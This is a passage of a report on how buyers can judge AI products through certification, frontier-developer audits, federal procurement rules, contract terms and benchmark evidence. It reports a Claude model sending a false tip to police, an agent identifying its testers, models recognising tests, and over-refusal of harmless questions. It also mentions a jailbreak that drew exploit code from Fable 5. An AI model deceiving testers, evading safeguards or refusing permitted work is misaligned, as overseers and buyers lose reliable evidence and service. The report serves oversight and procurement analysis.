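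AIUC-1 is more relevant to the pension administrator than the other three documents because it covers reliability and includes tests of the agent. But certification only shows that an agent met the scheme's requirements on the scheme's own tests, which probably don't include letters about pensions. There is also little public evidence yet on whether certified agents cause fewer problems. Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate's worth will depend on its structure, governance and market acceptance.

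### Graded audits of frontier developers

A buyer of a certified agent still depends on the company that trained the underlying model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of those companies in which the auditors have deep access to confidential information, with each audit graded by how much confidence it justifies. The four grades are called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several co-authors work for organisations that could do such audits or benefit from them, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC.

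| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could establish | Estimated cost | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and a few internal documents | One system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 | First examples completed |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews and a partial view inside the model | The company ran its tests and followed its release rules as described, in the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Proposed; possible by mid-2026 |
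| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment and corner-cutting would come to light | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Even a determined attempt to deceive the auditors would probably fail | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; perhaps late 2027 |

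Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates loose. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's work inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it mainly examined one question, the speed of AI research.

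The grades would help buyers because "independently audited" can currently describe an audit of almost any scope. A company could truthfully use the phrase after three weeks of tests on one model, even if it had told the auditors nothing about its other models.

The paper also explains how an accurate audit can mislead buyers. The auditor may examine the best-behaved model in a company's range while customers use a cheaper one, or the vendor may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. The paper proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes. That would suit buyers well, but nobody has agreed how large a change should make a certificate lapse.

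### Whether a vendor followed its own safety framework

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but implementation can be mixed, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025). An auditor can ask a company for proof that it kept each promise in its framework.

A dispute about Google shows why internal records matter. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In early 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on that older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google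 released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Model Republic that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Model Republic could only infer this, but an auditor with access to Google's records could have looked up which model was running and when Google tested it.

Audits of companies' practices have barely begun. METR has checked whether parts of Anthropic's risk reports were well supported, which is narrower than checking a whole framework. The Future of Life Institute found that company frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, though it credited Anthropic with committing to them.

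Governments are starting to ask for independent audits. An Illinois law passed in 2026 requires frontier developers to have one every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, helped with the wording. There are only proposals at the federal level, including a June draft of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) with a section on independent verification. OpenAI has endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

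Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies will write their own minimum internal standards for their safety controls and have until January 31 to put them in place, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist.

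### Who pays the auditor

The audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Accounting has had this problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients.

One remedy is to limit the share of an audit firm's fees that comes from any single client, and accountants often use 10% or 15% of annual fees as the benchmark. Staying under that limit is difficult with so few frontier developers. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House agreement, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each.

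Another remedy is to rotate auditors. US law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years, and the EU generally makes companies change audit firms after ten. Studies of rotation have had mixed results, and a new AI auditor would need time to learn how a developer works. The field is also so small that a replacement may not be available.

There is better evidence for having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully than those whom factories chose and paid as usual, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several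 things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than judgements about AI risk. Still, the experiment supports proposals to fund AI audits through an industry levy, a pool run by a regulator, or insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think there isn't yet enough evidence to choose between these.

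### Criteria and qualified auditors

An honest auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the White House agreement does not define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair, because a firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently then audit them.

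A group of evaluation organisations has written a first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, limits on their access and restrictions on what they may publish. The standard improves how evaluators work but does not specify how safe a model should be. Brundage and colleagues want a body to inspect the auditors themselves, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. They acknowledge that conflicts of interest in accounting have persisted since then.

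Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They suggest accrediting auditors at several levels, training academics, and letting large accounting firms hire specialists for the technical parts. California has gone further, with a registry of AI auditors and a ban on unregistered ones. This could keep out incompetent firms, but slow registration could worsen the shortage.

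Experience with ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that a supply of accredited auditors can develop fairly quickly when the task is to check a management system. The audit firm Sensiba says the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, nine months after publication, and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. It will probably take longer to train people who can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

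Legal liability could make auditors more careful, although Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even with its whole business at stake. Liability may also make small AI auditors too cautious. An evaluator paid $500,000 could be sued by a developer worth hundreds of billions after an unfavourable report, so it might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. They would keep it narrow, so that a customer harmed by a badly audited model still has someone to sue.

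## How public and private purchasers use this evidence

Buyers usually look at audit reports and certificates during a security review, when their IT staff check how a vendor would protect their data. System cards, rankings and government reports are more useful earlier, while buyers are still deciding which products to consider. By the time buyers run their own tests, they may have only one or two candidates left.

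US federal agencies follow written rules for most of these steps. The main rules are in two memoranda from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) covers the whole purchase, from market research to the end of the contract. Eight months later, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) added requirements for large language models.

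| Stage | Evidence a buyer can use | What the memoranda tell agencies to do |
|---|---|---|
| Market scan | Government reports, system cards, independent rankings | Research the market and, where practicable, see the product work in realistic conditions |
| Tender or questionnaire | The vendor's documents and written answers | Request four items from every language model vendor |
| Security review | Audit reports and FedRAMP evidence | Get an official's authorisation before using the system |
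| Pilot | The buyer's own test | Test the products on offer as far as practicable before choosing |
| Contract | Everything the buyer has relied on so far | Include terms on testing, privacy, data and changing vendors |
| Renewal | Results and incidents since the purchase | Check whether the product is still worth its cost, and decide in advance what would end its use |

### What federal agencies must test and request

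M-25-22 applies to contracts whose tenders were issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals after that date. It doesn't cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature. For example, a word processor that corrects spelling is exempt, but probably not if an agency buys it mainly for its AI features.

The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data that it has defined itself. This data should be as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. A benefits office might set aside 500 old applications as test data and never show them to the vendor.

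If the vendor hosts the model, it is hard to keep test data from the vendor because every question passes through its servers. M-25-22 suggests avoiding this by building a test environment on the agency's own network. It also requires contracts to permanently ban vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. The ban protects the test set from contamination if the vendor complies.

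The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to finish its tests. An agency can let the vendor do the testing instead, but must supervise it closely. It must also ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable, which is a standard few system cards would meet.

These rules are demanding on paper, but the word "practicable" gives a hurried agency a lot of leeway. The test results may also not reach other buyers. Contracts cannot stop an agency from disclosing results internally, but Vought does not require publication, and only executive branch agencies can use the shared collection of purchasing advice that the memorandum ordered. Without access to the results, a city council considering the same product would have to repeat the tests.

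M-26-04 has a narrower purpose. It puts into effect Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which says that models bought by agencies should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask each vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides or other help for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

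An agency may ask for more information, such as the vendor's bias tests and methods, its system prompts, or details of any changes a reseller has made to the model. If the agency buys through a reseller, the information it gets may depend on whether the original developer cooperates.

Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are fair, because an agency can meet the minimum by collecting documents that the vendor wrote for other customers, and a contract signed before the memorandum may stay unchanged until the agency uses an option to extend it. Under M-25-22, the agency is still supposed to test the product itself, which partly makes up for the first weakness.

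M-26-04 says agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are "material", so that agencies can end the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) turned the memorandum into mandatory purchasing policy for its contracting officers. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

Neither memorandum requires an agency to obtain a test result from CAISI or UK AISI, so under these rules an agency could buy a model that no government body has tested for dangerous capabilities.

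### CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other federal agencies. In 2025 it launched USAi, a secure platform on which government staff can try models from several companies. GSA says they can do this before deciding what to buy. Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

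On March 18, 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA evaluate models for the platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the two bodies will develop ways to test performance, security and functionality in the work federal employees do. This differs from CAISI's national security testing. For instance, an agency that receives 10,000 public comments on a proposed regulation needs to know whether a model's summary leaves out the main objections.

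CAISI supplies the tools and methods, including advice on choosing benchmarks and interpreting results, while GSA evaluates the models. The agreement covers assessment before deployment and measurement afterwards. GSA also promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use for their own purchases. Neither announcement included a release date for these or a commitment to publish scores for named models.

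CAISI has a small budget, so teaching agencies to test models is probably a better use of its time than testing models for them. But an agency that tries a model on USAi and then buys it as part of a case-management package will need to test it again within that package.

Two other NIST projects may eventually help buyers outside the federal government. In July 2026 NIST launched its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they cannot see. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment so that the test questions don't end up in anyone's training set. In its road map (NIST (2026)), NIST promises common data, measurements and scoring, which would remove a major difficulty in comparing two vendors' system cards.

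The programme is still small, and NIST designed it mainly for researchers. Its first three tasks all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A genetics laboratory might soon find a relevant result there, but a law firm won't until NIST adds document tasks.

The other project is a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives. The public comment period closed on October 6.

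### Public buyers in Britain and the EU

UK AISI does not approve or certify models, so British buyers cannot require its certification in a tender. A department can read the institute's posts when drawing up a shortlist, but it has to decide for itself what they mean for its purchase.

The British government's AI Playbook, from February 2025, tells departments to involve their commercial staff from the start of an AI project. A separate procurement note includes optional questions for bidders about whether they used AI to write the bid and whether they will use it to deliver the service. A council could learn from the answers that a housing-repairs contractor plans to use a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot gives tenants the right advice.

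Public buyers in the EU can attach a set of voluntary model clauses to their AI contracts. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses follow the EU AI Act's requirements, including those on technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy, but the buyer and supplier must agree on how accurate the system has to be. Buyers will have trouble proving a breach if they write only "state of the art" instead of an error rate and a method of measuring it.

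### Contract terms that make evidence binding

A vendor has no duty to keep its product as it was when somebody tested it, unless the contract creates one.

GSA spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause for this purpose. It published a first draft in March and a much-revised one on June 17. In an October 1 article, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) reported that the agency had issued the clause as a "deviation", which lets it depart from the normal acquisition regulation before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 with some of the changes that industry had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved, but they still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

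*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) details the terms of the June draft. GSA changed the draft again before October, so its deadlines are best read as examples of what a powerful buyer has asked for.

#### Versions and changes

The contract should first specify what the buyer is getting. "An assistant built on Claude Fable 5" would have described both the product of June 10 and the one that returned on July 1 with a stricter filter. A better description would include the model version, the filters and tools that come with it, and how long that version will stay available.

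GSA's June draft required contractors to give at least 30 days' notice of a planned material change, such as replacing the model or the company that hosts it. If contractors found that a change might make the output less truthful, more biased or less safe, they had to report this within seven days, with some leeway in an emergency.

Advance notice of a model change is of little use to a buyer who can't try the new version. A company might need three weeks to test a model on its own work. If the vendor gives 30 days' notice but opens access to the replacement on day 25, the company has only five days to test it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) praises GSA's clause for combining notice of a change with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer, and recommends the same structure for private contracts.

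Vought also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it replaces the old one. If the new version fails to meet them after release, the vendor would have to restore the old one. This right is valuable, but a vendor may be unable to honour it for long if the old version is about to be retired or has just been found to have a serious security flaw.

#### Testing and publishing

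The June draft allowed the government to run automated tests at any time, without warning and with its own benchmarks. The government had to reveal its methods only if it took action against the contractor over biased output. This secrecy stops anyone from tuning a model to pass, though contractors may reasonably dislike being judged by a test they can't see.

A private buyer should get written permission for any test that attacks the product. Someone who sends an assistant a hundred emails with hidden malicious instructions looks much like a real attacker, and the vendor's monitoring might suspend the account.

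A buyer that is allowed to test a model may not be allowed to publish the results. Suppose a hospital finds that its AI assistant leaves allergies out of summaries. Under a confidentiality clause, the hospital might be free to warn its own doctors but not other hospitals. A sensible compromise is to give the vendor a set period to fix the fault, after which the buyer may publish. Security researchers have long used similar arrangements for software flaws.

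#### Incidents and warranties

GSA's draft required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours to the contracting officer and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, then send daily updates and preserve their logs for 90 days. Such a deadline normally starts when the vendor discovers the problem, so it would not have shortened the two months Anthropic took to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A buyer of an agent with wide permissions should therefore also ask how often the vendor checks for problems.

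A warranty is a promise about a product that gives the buyer a remedy if the promise turns out to be false. Vendors are more willing to promise that a service will match its documentation than that its answers will be correct. A buyer who wants a promise about accuracy needs to define its terms carefully, because chance affects the results of any test.

Suppose the vendor promises that no more than 2% of summaries will contain a serious error, and the buyer checks 300 and finds nine that do, or 3%. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 2% would produce nine or more errors in about 15% of such samples, so this result alone doesn't establish a breach. If the contract instead sets the threshold for failure at 12 errors in 300, that tool would fail only about 2% of the time, while a tool with a true rate of 5% would fail about four times in five. The two sides also need to agree on who chooses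 the summaries and what counts as a serious error.

#### Leaving

An exit clause covers what happens to the buyer's data, how long the service continues and who pays for the move. Vought tells agencies to use the tender to address the risk of depending on one vendor. They can ask for data in a format that another product can read, and for rights to any code or models produced under the contract.

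GSA's June draft required secure deletion of government data at the end of the contract. A contractor that lost the contract for breaking the rules on bias could also have to pay reasonable shutdown costs, capped at a preset percentage of the contract's value. Zava advises private buyers to secure export rights when they sign and to keep a "warm fallback", a second service ready to take over.

### How the federal terms reach private companies

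A private buyer may want all these terms but get few of them. Zava warns companies not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A ten-person accounting firm that subscribes to a chatbot will probably have to accept the standard agreement, and its best protection is a short commitment that lets it leave.

But some companies will have to negotiate, because the federal terms apply to their own work. The June draft covered contractors whose language models processed government data, even when the contract was for something else. A consulting firm that used a chatbot to draft a report for an agency could be covered. The draft sorted AI suppliers into four roles, including the model's developer and the company that operates it, and gave each role a supplementary clause.

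The consulting firm would then have to obtain promises from a vendor many times its size. Pullin and colleagues point out that the vendor may have no contract with the government and may not even know that a contractor is using its model for government work. They advise contractors to list every model they use, check their existing agreements for conflicts and record cases in which a model refuses a legitimate government request.

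Refusals were one of the most contentious subjects in the first draft. In March, GSA wanted a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have barred a system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. It dropped both demands in June. If kept, they would also have weakened the published evidence, because a safeguard evaluation of a model that refuses dangerous requests is of little use for judging a version that isn't allowed to refuse.

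### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of these terms could have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June 2026. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, and switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that night. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown said it was unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

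Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

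Anthropic later repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence. If the results are right, the government removed a product for an ability that customers could still get from products it left on the market.

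Officials treated a narrow jailbreak as grounds for stopping exports. A buyer could not have predicted this from the testing before launch, which had found no universal jailbreak, and neither vendors nor customers could have learned it from a public standard.

Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first of these. A shared scale might make the next decision easier to predict, but only if the government agrees to use it.

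#### How access returned

The Commerce Department restored access in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 the department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to named organisations without a licence. It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed this decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

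Customers who used Fable 5 directly through Anthropic regained access on July 1. Those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had only a promise that access would return "as quickly as possible". Most subscription plans included the model, within limits, until July 7, after which users had to pay for it with usage credits.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a Reuters report on techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Customers therefore depend partly on promises between their vendor and the government, which customers did not negotiate and may not be able to read.

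#### Planning for another suspension

Fable 5 was off for about 18 days in June alone, while a 99.9% uptime guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Such a guarantee would still have given customers little help, because contracts commonly excuse a vendor that stops a service to obey the law. Buyers can ask for protections that cover legally required suspensions, such as a refund for the lost period, a right to end the contract if the suspension lasts more than a week or two, and continued access to stored data.

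The buyer also needs another model to switch to. In June, a customer of Fable 5 could have moved to Opus 4.8 under the same account. Earlier in the year, a federal agency would have needed a model from another company, because in February President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose", wanting exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and defence contractors could no longer use its models on government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

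Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own product as dangerous. Either way, a company that cannot go three weeks without its AI system should have a fallback model from a different vendor, already tested on the company's own work.

International companies could also lose access for only some of their staff if the government again restricts a model by nationality and the vendor finds a way to check users' nationality. A bank with engineers in New York, London and Bangalore, for example, could find that only part of a team is allowed to use a tool the whole team depends on. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

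## From a published result to the product being bought

A buyer that has chosen a version and has permission to test it must still decide how much to rely on other people's published results. Even an accurate score can be a poor guide if the testers used a different configuration, more computing power or tasks unlike the buyer's, or if the model recognised the test or the questions were in its training data.

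### Different safeguards on different routes

A company can use the same model through the vendor's app, through a developer interface that lets its own software send requests, or inside another supplier's product. The safeguards can differ between these routes. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 months in which Anthropic's classifiers did not screen its contractors' exchanges with the model, a gap that a test of the public app would not have revealed.

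A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 led to a dispute about this kind of difference. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven AI services common voter questions, worded exactly as in Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

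Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web. Both statements could be true if the safeguards do little for questions like these. The web comparison could also have been too small to show a difference. If the testers had checked 30 web answers and found 10 wrong, the true error rate could have been between about 19% and 51%.

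Voters mostly use the app, so the web results matter more to them. But a county election office that wants an assistant on its own website would probably build it on the developer interface. If Anthropic's explanation is right, that office should expect to supply some safeguards itself.

An average over everything people do with Claude would hide this fault. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app are about elections or voting. If Claude got a third of those wrong and everything else right, its overall error rate would be below 0.2%.

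### Scaffolds and computing budgets

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, argues that testers should report an agent's capability as a curve of score against token budget. In the institute's hacking tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. On two software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

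A low token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. The institute estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, and millions for an hour's work. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance on a task that takes about four hours. If a claims agent works the same way, it will run out of tokens on the 200-page injury file at a limit that is ample for a broken-window claim. But the institute has so far tested this pattern only in hacking and software.

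More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. A claims agent can check a sum, but it has no similar way to test whether refusing a claim was the right decision.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind much of the briefing, also shows how the scaffold affects a score. Six models ran with the same scaffold on five benchmarks. The scaffold summarised an agent's earlier work when the record got too long, and it allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had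 been saved.

Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark. Telling models whether their answers were correct helped most on a software-repair test and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Nobody will tell an insurer's AI agent that its decision is wrong before the letter goes out, so a score that depends on such feedback overstates how well the agent would perform for the insurer. A score from a test with one try and a tight token limit might understate it.

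Evaluators choosing a token budget risk underestimating the model if the budget is too small and paying for unproductive tokens if it is too large, as UK AISI noted in earlier work on hacking. A buyer has an easier choice because it can test with the limit its supplier will set.

### Right once and right every time

Most published scores show how often a model is right on a single try. A company that handles thousands of similar cases also needs the model to stay right when the same request is worded slightly differently.

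Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The Google researchers asked 18 models every question six times. They used the answers to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

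The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which required all 16 answers to be right. The gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, greatly affected some models' scores. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92.4% to 74.3% on the stricter measure when the researchers switched it to low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings. A buyer whose supplier runs a model at low effort therefore can't estimate its score by subtracting a standard amount from the published one.

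These figures don't show how often the models make mistakes in ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and gave the models no tools. Some of the failures were refusals. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although all the questions were harmless, and this lowered its score on the stricter measure by 4.4 points. Refusals matter to an insurer because genuine claims can mention assaults, drugs or explosions, though a missing draft is easy to notice.

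### Familiar questions and recognised tests

To reduce the risk of contamination, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. An insurer has an advantage here because its old claim files are private, so a model is unlikely to have seen them.

An industry association could use the same advantage to compare models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers and specialists can contribute their own data and tasks to NIST's blind-test programme, and NIST will test leading models on them and share how they compare.

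A model's familiarity with a problem can cause mistakes as well as inflate its scores. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model missed a detail that had been changed to test it, and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. An insurance policy with one unusual exclusion could cause a similar mistake, since a model has probably read many standard policies. A good test would include several such policies.

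Models that recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in UK AISI's simulations, are harder to guard against. An agent may also work out who is testing it. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent in a closed test environment, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Signs that a task is a test probably affect a model's conduct more than its accuracy, because models usually try to read a claim correctly either way. A buyer that wants to know whether an agent stays within its limits should make the test look like normal work, with real files, ordinary account names and no folder called "AI pilot". It should then check whether the agent behaves the same way on live cases.

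### Work unlike the buyer's

A change of language alone can make a result irrelevant. In the voting test, 32% of the Spanish questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An insurer with Spanish-speaking customers needs to include claims written in Spanish in its test.

Models have more trouble with images than with text. About 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam came from visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on groups of text questions and 64% to 89% on groups with images. A model that reads typed letters well may still miscount the broken tiles in a photograph of a roof.

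Staff may also be bad at guessing which cases will be difficult for the model. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of questions people got wrong most often tended to be the ones models got right, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. In an analysis of a science benchmark, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings and how difficult the questions were for 22 models. A claims manager who tests an agent only on cases that seem difficult may therefore leave out simple cases that it gets wrong.

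### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent handles 300 test claims without a serious error. This doesn't show that it never makes one. If its true error rate were p and the claims were independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n claims would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

If a test of 300 claims finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1%. An insurer with 50,000 claims a month could therefore still have up to 500 serious errors a month. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would need to test about 3,000 claims and find no serious errors.

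Most tests turn up a few errors, and then the buyer needs a larger sample to support the same conclusion.

| Serious errors found | Claims needed to show a rate below 1%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The insurer has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it tests 299 claims, finds an error and then extends the test to 473, it has given the agent two chances to pass, and the confidence is below 95%.

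Errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a task of 20 independent steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). To complete 95% of such tasks without a mistake, it would have to get about 99.7% of steps right.

### When independence fails

Both calculations assume that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, which is often wrong. If an agent gets each of the 20 steps wrong on 3% of claims, the share of claims it handles without any mistakes can be anywhere from 40%, if no two failures fall on the same claim, to 97%, if they all fall on the same claims. An agent can also correct an early mistake, so a failed step doesn't always spoil the result.

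Humanity's First Exam provides some evidence on how failures cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of single tries. If those failures had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of the groups. It did so in 92.4%, because it failed a few questions nearly every time and answered the rest almost perfectly.

Failures on the four questions in a group were much closer to independent. Kelly and colleagues calculated from Gemini 4 Carbon's results on individual questions that it would get everything right in 77.4% of groups if failures on different questions were unrelated. It actually did so in 80.5%. So getting one version of a question right is weak evidence that a model will get the next version right.

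Models from different vendors also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. An insurer that uses a second model to check the first may find that both make the same mistake.

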